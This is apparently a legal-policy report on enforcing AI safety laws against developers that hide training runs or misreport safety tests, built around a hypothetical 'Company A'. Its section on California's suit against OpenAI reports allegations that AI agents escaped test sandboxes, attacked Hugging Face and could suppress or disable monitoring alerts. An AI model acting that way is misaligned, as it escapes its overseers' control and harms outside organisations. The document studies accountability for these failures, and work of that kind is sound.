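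In September 2026 the Midas Project alleged at least three more violations. OpenAI had published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, in May to meet its duty under SB 53. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that the framework commits the company to assigning each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of their system cards gave a tier in any category.

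OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its safety work and the newer document as an explanation of how that work fits particular regulations. It had tested the new models under the Preparedness Framework and rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level. The Midas Project answered that the Preparedness Framework includes no assessment of loss of control.

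The September allegation looks easier to prove. An enforcer would need only the framework and the three system cards, and would not have to establish what any model could do. OpenAI might say that it assigned the tiers privately, but then its transparency reports left out results that SB 53 required it to summarise. If it never assigned them, it did not follow its framework. To avoid both conclusions, OpenAI would have to persuade a judge that its Preparedness tests amounted to the promised assessment, which is difficult for a category those tests did not cover.

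The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, says the law requires very little, since companies choose their own rules and may change them. Punishing broken promises without requiring a minimum amount of detail will encourage developers to make vague ones. Prosecutors can check whether a developer kept a promise to give every model a tier, but they have almost nothing to check if it promised only "appropriate" testing.

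### New York, Illinois and South Korea

As amended, New York's RAISE Act closely resembles SB 53. It applies to developers of similar size and requires them to publish frameworks and report truthfully, but it allows only 72 hours to report a safety incident. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The legislature originally approved maximums of $10 million and $30 million.

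Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits of developers starting in 2028. Audits could address a weakness of the other laws, which leave the developer to describe its own tests. An auditor who compared Company A's published report with its raw results would have found the contradiction without an employee coming forward.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP to identify and reduce risks throughout a model's life and to report the results to the science ministry. If a developer neglects these duties, the ministry must first order it to correct the breach, and can fine it only if it disobeys. The fine is at most 30 million won (about $20,000), so the order matters far more than the fine to a company with a turnover of 20 billion.

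### Runs whose model never leaves the company

If Company A had kept its model for its own staff and said nothing, probably none of these laws would let an authority punish it for staying silent.

The difficulty in the EU is that the Act places these duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, defined as someone who develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the market. A company that never offers its model to anyone in the EU does not fit this definition. The Act also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before their release.

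The Commission reads the Act more broadly. It told Soares (2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*) that the duty to reduce systemic risk applies from the start of the large pre-training run until the model is retired. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier, quoted by The New Indian Express, said that the rules apply from the testing phase if a provider loses control of a model and this affects the EU's internal market. Four members of the European Parliament, including Benifei, say the current rules do not apply to research, testing or development. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there was no consensus and described the Act as product legislation, designed around the point when a product goes on sale.

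The Commission's lifecycle argument works well for a model that eventually reaches the market. Company A released its model in February 2026, so its conduct during training in September 2025 is part of that model's lifecycle, and it cannot claim that the early months were exempt research. The argument is much weaker for a model that is never released, because there is no release to connect the training to. Regnier's statement does not cover that case either, since it concerns a model that has escaped and done damage, and a hidden run that goes smoothly does not affect the internal market. European courts would probably treat these fines as criminal in nature, so they are likely to require a clear rule before punishing a company for silence alone.

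In the intermediate case, a company plans a release and then changes its mind. Article 52 supports the Commission's position, because the deadline usually falls during training and the notice is meant to warn the AI Office of a coming model. If Company A had planned in September 2025 to sell the model and had cancelled the launch in January, its notice would already have been months overdue. The company would answer that it never became a provider of that model. It would probably also deny that it had ever decided on a launch, so the case could depend on sales plans and launch calendars. The Commission's position is reasonable, but no court has tested it.

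A company can also place a model on the market without letting outsiders use it directly. The law firm Freshfields notes that the Commission's guidelines include models used in internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others. If Company A used its hidden model to check every request that customers sent to a smaller public model, the hidden model would probably count. Distillation is harder to classify. A company that distils a hidden large model and sells only the small one has used the large model to make a product, but it no longer needs the large model once training is over, so it is debatable whether the large model is "essential" to the service.

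Under SB 53, a company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it begins a sufficiently large training run, whether or not it puts the model on the market. But the law does not require the company to announce the run. The required framework describes how the company handles risk and need not list its models, and the transparency report is due only when someone outside the company gets access to a model.

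The summaries of internal use come closest. If Company A's staff had used the hidden model for research and the company had assessed the danger of that use, it would have had to send the state a summary of the assessment or face a penalty. SB 53 also limits the excuse that a company made no assessment and so had nothing to summarise. A large developer's framework must describe how it assesses catastrophic risk from internal use, and ignoring the framework is a separate violation. The remaining loophole is a model that the company trains and stores but doesn't use.

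False statements are easier to penalize than silence under either law. SB 53's ban on false statements covers all of a developer's frontier models, released or not, so Company A would risk a penalty if it announced that none of them posed a catastrophic risk while hiding one that did. In the EU, a company with another model on the market must answer the Commission's questions about that model's compliance. If the Commission has good reason to ask about an undeclared run as part of that inquiry and the company denies that the run exists, the Commission can fine it under ground (b) of Article 101, even if its earlier silence was lawful.

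Developers have some reason to defend the gap. A model that nobody outside the company can use seems unlikely to hurt the public, though the incidents of 2026 weaken this argument. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that two models, one of them unreleased, broke out and attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them. A list of unfinished projects would also be valuable to competitors, which is a reason to keep notices confidential but not to abolish them. Executive Order 14110 had called for reports whether or not a model was released, and Congress has passed nothing to replace it.

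Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI has asked for an amendment requiring developers to monitor models before release, during training and evaluation, for conduct that could breach other organisations' systems. This would address incidents like the one at Hugging Face, but a developer could comply and still keep a training run secret. To close that gap, the law would need to require developers to report training runs based only on their size, and penalise them for missing the deadline.

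### Which duties Company A breached

This gap does not cover Company A because it became a provider when it released its model. The company breached Article 52 by failing to give notice, although the fine faces the timing problems of the gap year. California cannot charge the company for that failure.

The February report falls mainly under California law. If the test measured a catastrophic risk, the report contains a banned false statement, and it also fails as a transparency report because it misstates a result that SB 53 required Company A to include. The company committed a further violation if its framework called for a halt or extra safeguards after a failed test and it went ahead without them. The April compliance statement breaches the separate ban on false claims about following the framework. The attorney general might even cite the September answer, since the ban does not specify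 who must receive the statement, but the Commission would more naturally handle a false statement to a regulator in Brussels.

The Commission would need to examine more than the February report. Company A did run the test, so it performed at least that part of its duty to evaluate the model. But the model failed, and if the company then released it without reducing the danger, the company breached its Article 55 duty to mitigate systemic risk. That breach may have continued after the fining power began in August. The company also breached Article 53 if it put the false result in its technical documentation or gave it to companies building on the model.

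Company A's misleading answer of 10 September 2026 falls under ground (b) and is the simplest charge in the case. The Commission would need to prove what the internal results were and that the company was at least negligent in misreporting them. It would not have to prove how large the run was or whether the model was dangerous.

| Wrong | EU AI Act (enforced by the Commission) | SB 53 (enforced by California's attorney general) | Company A |
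|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding a training run | Article 52: notice within two weeks for a model above 10^25 FLOP. Doubtful if the model never reaches the market. | No duty to report a run. A summary is due if the company assesses catastrophic risk from internal use. | Breached Article 52 in September 2025 |
| Misreporting capabilities | Article 53: accurate documentation and information for companies using the model. Article 101, ground (b): no misleading answers to requests. | Ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Duty to report assessment results with a new model. | Breached SB 53 in February 2026 if the test measured a catastrophic risk, and is liable under ground (b) for its answer in September |
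| Misdescribing safety testing | Articles 53 and 55: test the model, document the tests and reduce the risks. Article 101, ground (b), as above. | Ban on false statements about following the framework. Duty to follow it. | Breached SB 53 in April 2026, and Article 55 if it left the danger unreduced |

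## Using general laws against deception

The AI Act and SB 53 may not cover all of Company A's conduct. SB 53 covers the February report only if the failed test measured a catastrophic risk, and no article of the AI Act appears to forbid publishing a false score. Older laws against deception can fill these gaps because they apply to false claims about almost any product, by developers of any size. They are also becoming easier to use. Pao, Brien and Quinn, partners at the law firm Cooley, argue in *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (2026) that the new AI statutes force companies to create detailed records, which enforcers and investors can compare with the companies' other statements.

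The choice among these laws depends mainly on whom the company misled: its customers, its investors or a government.

### Misleading customers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on deceptive practices that covers most American businesses. It must show that a company's statement or omission was likely to mislead customers acting reasonably, and that it was material, meaning likely to affect what customers buy or how they use it. The FTC does not have to prove that the company intended to deceive or that anyone lost money. A factual claim is also deceptive if the company had no reasonable basis for it at the time, so Company A could not defend its February report with a favourable test run later. The sanction is weak, however, because the FTC can usually obtain only an order to stop for a first violation, with fines if the company disobeys.

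California's Unfair Competition Law bans business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. Fraud is easier to prove under this law than in an ordinary fraud case. In *Committee on Children's Television v. General Foods* (1983), the state's Supreme Court held that a practice is fraudulent if it is likely to deceive members of the public, even if nobody can show that it did. A court can also treat a breach of another statute as a breach of this law, because the practice is unlawful. The attorney general can seek up to $2,500 per violation. The four-year limit for bringing a case over Company A's February report would run until February 2030, a much safer deadline than the one that may apply under SB 53.

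Europe's closest equivalent is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, which national consumer authorities enforce. It bans false claims that are likely to change a consumer's decision. It also covers a company that says it is bound by a code of conduct and then breaks a firm, verifiable commitment in it, which could matter for developers that advertise their adherence to the EU's code of practice. Italy's competition authority used its national version of these rules to fine Volkswagen €5 million in 2016 for selling diesel cars rigged to pass emissions tests while advertising their environmental merits. The directive protects only consumers, so it would not cover a false score that misled only corporate customers.

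### Misleading investors

American securities law punishes lies told in connection with buying or selling shares and other investments. The SEC, the federal markets regulator, must prove that a statement was false or misleading, that it would have mattered to a reasonable investor, and that the company knew it was false or was reckless about it. Private investors must also show that they relied on the statement and lost money because of it. Pao and colleagues cite a count of 16 AI-related class actions by investors in 2025, more than twice the number in 2023.

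Securities fraud law also applies to developers that are not listed on a stock exchange. In 2018 the SEC charged Theranos, a private company that had raised more than $700 million, with exaggerating what its blood-testing machine could do. If Company A used the false report to sell shares to a venture fund after February 2026, the fund and the SEC could both have a case. The report would not be enough without a sale or purchase of securities.

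### Settlements over exaggerated AI claims

| Company and enforcer | Claim | Evidence against it | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces Technologies (Texas, 2024) | Its software for summarising hospital records made severe errors less than once in 100,000 cases. | The attorney general investigated how the company measured errors and alleged that the rate was probably inaccurate. | No fine. The company must explain what its accuracy figures mean and how it calculates them. |
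| Evolv (FTC, 2024) | Its AI scanners detected all weapons at school entrances and ignored harmless items. | Scanners missed weapons, including a seven-inch knife that a student used in a stabbing. | No fine. The company must stop making unsupported claims and let some schools cancel their contracts. |
| Workado (FTC, 2025) | Its detector of AI-written text was 98 per cent accurate. | Independent tests found 53 per cent accuracy on general text. | No fine. The company must have evidence for future claims and notify customers. |
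| Delphia (SEC, 2024) | Its AI used clients' personal data to choose investments. | The company had not built the system it described. | $225,000 |
| Global Predictions (SEC, 2024) | It was the first regulated AI financial adviser. | The SEC found the claim false. | $175,000 |

These companies settled without admitting wrongdoing, so no court tested the evidence. In each case the enforcer could check a fairly definite claim against a record or a test. A published statement that a model passed a hacking test is at least as definite. The sanctions would have little effect on a large developer, though, since Company A takes in $225,000 about every six minutes. The SEC also had an easier case to make than in most fraud cases, because investment advisers can be liable for careless misstatements.

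In December 2025 the FTC set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, whose writing assistant could produce detailed customer reviews with little input from the user. The FTC concluded that its complaint had not shown a violation and that the order burdened AI innovation. The reversal would give little support to a developer accused of lying, because the FTC had objected to what Rytr's customers might do with the tool and had not accused Rytr of misdescribing it. The order against Workado, which concerned the company's claim about its own product, became final in August 2025 under the same administration.

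### Misleading the federal government

18 U.S.C. § 1001 makes it a crime to lie knowingly and wilfully to the US government about a matter within its jurisdiction. Prosecutors need not show that the statement was made under oath or that the official believed it, only that it could have influenced a government decision. A developer that knowingly gives a federal agency false test results therefore risks prosecution, even if no law required it to share them. The statute does not cover Company A's September lie because the company told it to the European Commission.

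The best precedent for a false safety report comes from driverless cars. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car struck her, stopped, and dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise had to report the crash to the federal road safety regulator, but its report left out the dragging, although its staff had already seen video of it.

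Prosecutors charged Cruise under a related statute, 18 U.S.C. § 1519, which covers false records made to influence a federal investigation. In November 2024 Cruise admitted submitting a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. Prosecutors agreed to drop the charge after three years if Cruise cooperated and improved its compliance. The regulator had already imposed a $1.5 million penalty. The case was relatively easy to prove because Cruise was required to describe the crash and had a video showing what its report left out. An American AI developer has no general federal duty to report a training run, so prosecutors would have no equivalent report to examine.

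The False Claims Act covers companies that obtain federal money through falsehood. The government must prove that a claim for payment was false or misleading, that the company knew this or acted recklessly, and that the falsehood was material to the payment. It can recover three times its loss, plus a penalty for each claim. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), a clinic billed a public health programme for therapy by staff who lacked the required qualifications. The Supreme Court held that such a bill can be fraudulent if it describes the service but does not disclose that the provider broke a material requirement. However, if an agency knows about the breach and pays anyway, that is strong evidence that the requirement was not material.

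MORSECORP, a defence contractor, agreed in 2025 to pay $4.6 million to settle a case that resembles Company A's. It had reported a score of 104 out of 110 for its cybersecurity controls. In July 2022 a consultant told the company that the true score was minus 142, but it did not correct the figure until June 2023, after receiving a government subpoena. Company A would face similar liability if it had sold its model to a federal agency that made the safety result a condition of payment.

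### When a voluntary promise becomes enforceable

The FTC brought its first internet privacy case in 1998, accusing GeoCities, which hosted personal web pages, of sharing members' information without permission after promising not to. American companies generally had no legal duty to publish a privacy policy at the time, but once GeoCities published its promise, customers could take it as a fact about the service. The same reasoning applies to a safety framework or a blog post about testing, even if SB 53 does not cover the developer that published it.

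A broken promise is not automatically a deception. Suppose Company A wrote in 2025 that it would halt any release after a failed test, and meant it. The deception began when the company released a model after a failed test and left the promise online as a description of its practice. An enforcer therefore needs to know what the website said on each date as well as what happened in the laboratory. If Company A never intended to keep the promise, it was deceptive from the start.

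The promise also has to be specific enough to check. Courts call vague praise "puffery" and do not expect reasonable people to rely on it. As Pao and colleagues explain, a federal court in *Shamoon v. GM*, a lawsuit by investors after the Cruise crash, allowed claims over the company's statement that its cars had "Level 4 autonomy" but rejected claims over "fully driverless". Level 4 has a published technical definition, whereas investors would have understood "fully driverless" to mean only that nobody sat behind the wheel. A developer that claims to have tested its model "responsibly" is similarly hard to sue, but a claim that an outside laboratory ran a named test can be checked against records.

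The SEC's case against the software company SolarWinds shows how fraud law can apply to a voluntary safety document. Russian hackers had used SolarWinds' software to enter government networks, and in 2023 the SEC accused the company of hiding its poor security. In July 2024 a judge let the SEC pursue fraud claims over a security statement on the company's website, which described specific controls on passwords and access. He dismissed the claims over more general remarks in blog posts and podcasts. The SEC dropped the case in November 2025, so the decision shows only that a document like the security statement can support a lawsuit.

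Developers may argue that safety statements are contributions to public debate, which the US Constitution protects more strongly than advertising. Nike made a similar argument about press releases and letters to newspapers and universities, in which it had defended its record against accusations that it tolerated abusive conditions at factories in Asia. California's Supreme Court held in *Kasky v. Nike* (2002) that these were commercial speech, because Nike was making factual claims about its own operations to people who might buy its shoes. The state could therefore punish them if they were false or misleading. This reasoning applies well to a safety report, which describes the developer's own conduct and helps customers decide whether to trust the product, but poorly to a chief executive's prediction about the future of AI.

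General laws against deception give companies a reason to be vague, as does SB 53's rule that developers must follow their own frameworks. Pao and colleagues advise companies to use plain, non-technical language in public statements, since courts are then less likely to measure those statements against a formal definition. Consumer law cannot solve this problem because it punishes false details but generally does not require companies to give any. Statutes such as SB 53, which list what a report must contain, are a better remedy.

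### People v. OpenAI

The main test of these ideas began on 16 November 2026, when California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. The case concerns the July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by agents that had escaped from an OpenAI test. No court has yet ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law, as IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out.

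The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight. It also alleges that the company said it monitored its models robustly and tested them in sandboxes (isolated computing environments) strong enough to stop a model from escaping and causing damage.

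Bonta describes a very different practice. He alleges that OpenAI deliberately left out or removed safeguards in experiments with models, broke its own internal policies, and kept testing despite evidence that its defences could not contain the models. In the weeks before the attack, it allegedly ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it. According to the Associated Press, Bonta also cites the company's October report that agents working inside OpenAI could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

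These allegations vary in strength as evidence of deception. The late discovery is the most damaging, because a company that hears about a multi-day attack from the victim will struggle to show that it was watching constantly. OpenAI could still argue that its assurance concerned other tests. The removal of safeguards is weaker evidence, since developers often remove them to measure what a model can do. Breaking internal policies misled nobody if the public never saw them, so the violations help Bonta only if he can connect them to a public statement that OpenAI followed such policies.

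Bonta says that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK notes that the company reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. The dates of the incidents also matter, because an escape that OpenAI knew about before it promised strict control would be good evidence that the promise was misleading. An escape that it discovered afterwards would show that the testing was dangerous, but would be weaker evidence that the company had lied.

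Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. His office served a subpoena, a binding demand for evidence, at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). According to the complaint, OpenAI answered his subpoenas with publicly available information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026) reports the further allegation that the company withheld details of the full set of incidents it knew about. If true, these allegations would help Bonta justify a court order forcing OpenAI to disclose more, but they would not prove that the earlier safety claims were false.

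The lawsuit makes two claims, one under the Unfair Competition Law and one for public nuisance, and neither is brought under SB 53. A breach of SB 53 could still be alleged as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law. Bonta has good reason to prefer the older laws. They are not limited to claims about catastrophic risk, and they let a judge order OpenAI to change how it tests models, whereas SB 53's penalty clause provides for fines.

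For the nuisance claim, California must show that OpenAI's conduct substantially and unreasonably harmed or endangered a considerable number of people, but it need not show that OpenAI lied. According to IBTimes UK, the state argues that unsafe tests expose companies, public bodies and people online to more danger than the tests' benefit to society can justify. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeal court upheld a nuisance judgment against companies that promoted lead paint for use inside homes knowing it was dangerous. Bonta would be extending that precedent, because those companies encouraged the hazardous use, whereas OpenAI's agents escaped against its wishes.

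Bonta wants injunctions, the return of money or property acquired through unfair competition, disgorgement of profits, and a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, plus up to 100 parties he may name later. The total penalty will depend on how the court counts violations. One misleading web page could count as a single violation, or as one for each customer who saw it.

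OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He told the Associated Press that OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards, published detailed reports and engaged constructively with the attorney general. It also notified affected organisations and commissioned an independent report, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). Pointing to other laboratories may help OpenAI against the nuisance claim, because a court must decide what was unreasonable. It is a poor answer to the deception claim, since rivals' similar failures would not make OpenAI's assurances true. OpenAI's later disclosures cannot make them true either, although they may persuade a judge that a less intrusive order is enough.

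Other states are also using general laws. *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (MLex, 2026) reports that 15 attorneys general told OpenAI in August 2026 to preserve all materials relating to the intrusion. They believe the company may have broken consumer protection law. They also asked it to protect employees who report unlawful conduct, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, 2026). A preservation demand is useful in any concealment case because a company that deletes records after receiving one will find it hard to claim it did so innocently.

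Florida has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for deceptive practices. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accuses them of concealing serious risks from users and suppressing internal warnings. The state also alleges that OpenAI evaluated GPT-4o for only one week and that Altman personally overruled safety staff who wanted longer, according to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*. Because a short test is not deceptive in itself, Florida would need to connect it to something OpenAI told customers, such as a claim of thorough testing, or to a risk that the company's other statements hid.

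Unlike the attorney general, private plaintiffs can sue under California's Unfair Competition Law only if they have lost money or property because of the challenged practice, and they cannot collect civil penalties. In November 2026 four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under this law. Much of the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on the companies' own warnings that AI could cause catastrophe. Those warnings weaken an accusation of fraud, but they do not protect a company from the law's separate ban on unfair practices.

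### Why silence about a training run usually deceives nobody

Company A said nothing about its training run in the autumn of 2025. Under most deception laws, that silence is unlawful only if the company had a duty to disclose the run or if omitting it made something else the company said misleading.

The Supreme Court distinguished omissions from half-truths in statements to investors in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024). Macquarie owned a business that stored fuel, including a type of oil that a new international shipping rule would make much harder to sell. It did not discuss the rule in its financial reports, and its share price fell by about 41 per cent after it announced the lost business. The Court unanimously held that a half-truth can violate the main rule against misleading statements to investors, but a pure omission does not, even if the company had a legal duty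 to report the fact. Justice Sonia Sotomayor gave the example of a child who eats a whole cake. He commits a pure omission if he does not tell his parents, and tells a half-truth if he says only that he had dessert.

Criminal law is similar. Section 1001 also forbids concealing a material fact from the government, but courts apply this ban only when the person had a legal duty to disclose the fact. David Safavian, a federal official, had asked ethics lawyers whether he could accept a trip with a lobbyist, and a jury convicted him of concealing relevant facts. A federal appeals court overturned those convictions in 2008 because no law had clearly required him to volunteer the information.

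The FTC reached a comparable result on different grounds in *International Harvester* (1984). The company had not adequately warned farmers that hot fuel could spurt from its tractors and burn them. The FTC found this silence unfair because it caused serious injuries that farmers could not reasonably avoid, but not deceptive, because it gave buyers no particular impression. The unfairness rule could apply to a developer that hid a dangerous defect from its users, but it would be much harder to apply to a hidden training run that injured no one.

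A duty to speak can come from a statute such as the AI Act, a contract, or a decision to sell shares to the public. Anthropic, for example, filed an amended registration statement for a public offering on 10 November 2026. According to the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Anthropic warned investors in it that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. American law makes a company liable for omitting a material fact required in a registration statement, and investors do not have to prove intent to deceive. If Company A went public while hiding its breach of the AI Act, it might have to disclose the possible EU fine.

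Half-truths are easier to find, because companies rarely stay completely silent. Suppose that in January 2026 Company A had told customers that it notified regulators of "every large model we train". That statement would have been false because the company had not reported the autumn run, and both California and the FTC could have acted if the claim was likely to influence customers. An investigator should therefore search the company's blog posts, sales presentations and letters to investors for any statement about the size of its models or its dealings with regulators. If there is none, the hidden run remains a matter for Article 52, and the general laws reach only the false claims that Company A began making in February.

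## Finding an undisclosed training run and proving its size

To punish Company A for its missing notice, the Commission has to prove that the run exceeded 10^25 FLOP. California has to prove that it exceeded 10^26 before it can use SB 53 at all. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that the EU, the United States and the UK have all relied on compute figures that developers report, with no independent technical way to check them. Investigators therefore have to reconstruct a hidden run from what insiders tell them and from records that companies keep for other reasons.

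### Why an insider is likely to be the first source

Hundreds of people work on a large model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counts the contributors named in developers' own papers and gives totals of 287 for GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. The lists probably leave out others who could notice a large run, such as data-centre technicians and suppliers' staff.

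An engineer may know that a training run used 50,000 chips for months without knowing whether the company notified the European Commission. The Commission's public list of models with systemic risk can help, because employees can see whether a model is missing from it. Baker and colleagues also propose letting employees confidentially check their employer's declarations, because employees can't report a false figure they have never seen.

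SB 53 protects some of these people from retaliation. According to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, a summary on an online forum, an employee may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. If a report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

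SB 53 protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which may exclude the engineers who operate the chips and the accountants who pay for them. A missing EU notice does not violate SB 53, and the European Commission is not one of the authorities an employee may report to. California's general whistleblower law protects employees in any job, but only for reports about breaches of American law. Company A's employee is therefore safer reporting the false February result to California's attorney general than reporting the September run to Brussels.

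In the EU, Article 87 of the AI Act extends the Whistleblower Directive of 2019 to breaches of the Act. The directive protects employees, former employees, contractors and job applicants who had reasonable grounds to believe their report was true. They may report to an authority without telling the company first, and an employer that punishes them has to prove it had another reason. Article 87 began to apply on 2 August 2026, three months before Company A's employee came forward. But the directive works through the national laws of EU countries, so an engineer the company employs in San Francisco may be unable to rely on it.

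An insider's account will seldom prove the total amount of computation, and is more useful for working out which records to request. If the insider can name the cluster (a group of chips that work together), the job and the approximate dates, the Commission can request the records of that job. A vague answer is hard to punish if the request was vague too, but the company risks a separate fine if it answers a precise request incompletely.

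The internal reporting channel that SB 53 requires can also produce evidence. Large developers must share the reports with their officers and directors at least once a quarter, though a report need not go to anyone accused in it. A director who received a report will find it difficult to claim later that the company's leaders didn't know.

Authorities may not always be able to rely on insiders to report a hidden training run. Baker and colleagues point out that developers could need fewer people as AI takes over more of the engineering, and that nobody knows how reliably staff would speak up at a company with a loyal and secretive culture.

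### What a run leaves behind

| Record | Who holds it | How long it lasts | What it can prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud bills and customer records | The cloud provider and the developer's finance staff | Usually years, because of tax and accounting law | Who rented how many chips, of what type and for how long |
| Scheduler logs | Whoever operates the cluster | Days to indefinitely, depending on the settings | When a job began and ended, and how many chips it used |
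| Saved versions of the model | The developer | Years for the final version, often much less for earlier ones | How far training had progressed on a given date |
| Electricity data | The data centre and its electricity supplier | Usually years for bills, less for detailed readings | That a large number of chips worked hard for months |
| Chip purchases | The seller and the buyer | Usually years | The most computation the buyer's own chips could have done |
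| Staff messages | The developer | Months to years, depending on its deletion policy | What the company planned, and who knew |
| The model itself | The developer and anyone with a copy | As long as a copy exists | The number of parameters |

Cloud records are the best starting point if the developer rented its chips. Ansari reports that providers already log chip-hours (one chip-hour is one chip used for one hour), chip types, network layout and power draw for billing and fraud detection. Company A's run took about 139 million chip-hours, which would have cost about $280 million at an illustrative price of $2 each. The provider has to keep a record of income on that scale. German companies, for example, must keep invoices for eight years. The provider also has little reason to falsify its records to help a customer. But its bills do not show what the customer computed, and they do not exist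 if Company A used its own data centre.

In that case investigators need the logs of the scheduler, the program that assigns chips to jobs. These logs can show that 50,000 chips ran one job from September to December, which distinguishes a large training run from thousands of small experiments. How much survives depends on the software. Slurm, a widely used scheduler, keeps its accounting records unless an administrator sets a limit. Prometheus, a common monitoring tool, by default deletes its detailed measurements after 15 days. Company A's employee came forward more than ten months after the run ended, so the start date, end date and number of chips may well have survived while the measurements of how heavily the chips were used had been deleted. Investigators should therefore send a demand to preserve records before asking any detailed questions.

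Software can help investigators pick out training jobs from usage records. Ansari describes classifiers that recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs, using signals such as power consumption, network traffic and chip activity. Nobody has systematically tested them on companies trying to disguise their training. Classifiers are good enough for investigators to decide which job to examine first, but a court should want the job's own records.

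Electricity data is less specific. If each of Company A's chips drew its maximum of 700 watts, the chips alone would have used 840,000 kilowatt-hours a day. BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day in training, according to Ansari. But a climate simulation or a popular chatbot could draw as much power as Company A's run, and no published study has measured how often an inspector would mistake one for the other. Purchase records are limited too, since they prove only what a company could have done.

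Planning documents and staff messages can show what the company intended. Someone at Company A must have requested 50,000 chips before September 2025. A message from August reserving them until Christmas would refute the excuse that it had planned a smaller run. The message would also show when the two-week deadline began.

The simplest proof may be the technical documentation that the AI Act already requires of developers. It must include the computation and time used for training and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. If Company A recorded the true figure for computation, the Commission can establish the size of the run with a single request. Outside records can contradict a figure that is too low.

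The Commission may find it harder than California to get those outside records. As adopted in 2024, Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission demand documents from the developer but does not mention cloud providers or electricity suppliers. California's attorney general can subpoena companies that are not under suspicion, and has a reason to ask about the run because its size determines whether SB 53 applies. Both authorities would benefit from cooperating.

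### Calculating the total

The first of the two standard estimates starts from the hardware. For Company A, the number of chips, their peak speed and their utilisation give:

50,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 2×10^19 FLOP per second

At that rate the model passed 10^25 FLOP on day 6 and 10^26 on day 58 (28 October), halfway through the run.

Utilisation is the least certain figure in this calculation. Baker and colleagues report that it ranges from below 1 per cent to about 90 per cent, depending on the task, hardware and software, although developers commonly reach about 50 per cent in training. Suppose the detailed measurements are gone and investigators can only narrow utilisation down to between 30 and 50 per cent. The table compares Company A with a smaller developer that ran 2,700 of the same chips for the same time.

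| Utilisation | Company A | Smaller developer |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.5×10^26 | 8.1×10^24 |
| 40% | 2×10^26 | 1.08×10^25 |
| 50% | 2.5×10^26 | 1.35×10^25 |

The uncertainty does not affect the case against Company A. Its chips could have done 5×10^26 operations at full speed, so the run stayed below the European threshold only if utilisation was under 2 per cent, and below the Californian one only if it was under 20 per cent. A company that spends hundreds of millions on chips has a strong reason to use them more fully than that. The same uncertainty leaves open whether the smaller developer owed a notice, so an authority should not bring that case without measurements from the run or a second estimate.

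Investigators also need to check the peak speed. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) notes that the figure of 10^15 for Nvidia's H100 applies to calculations with 16-bit numbers. The chip can perform about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so investigators who use the wrong peak could be off by a factor of two.

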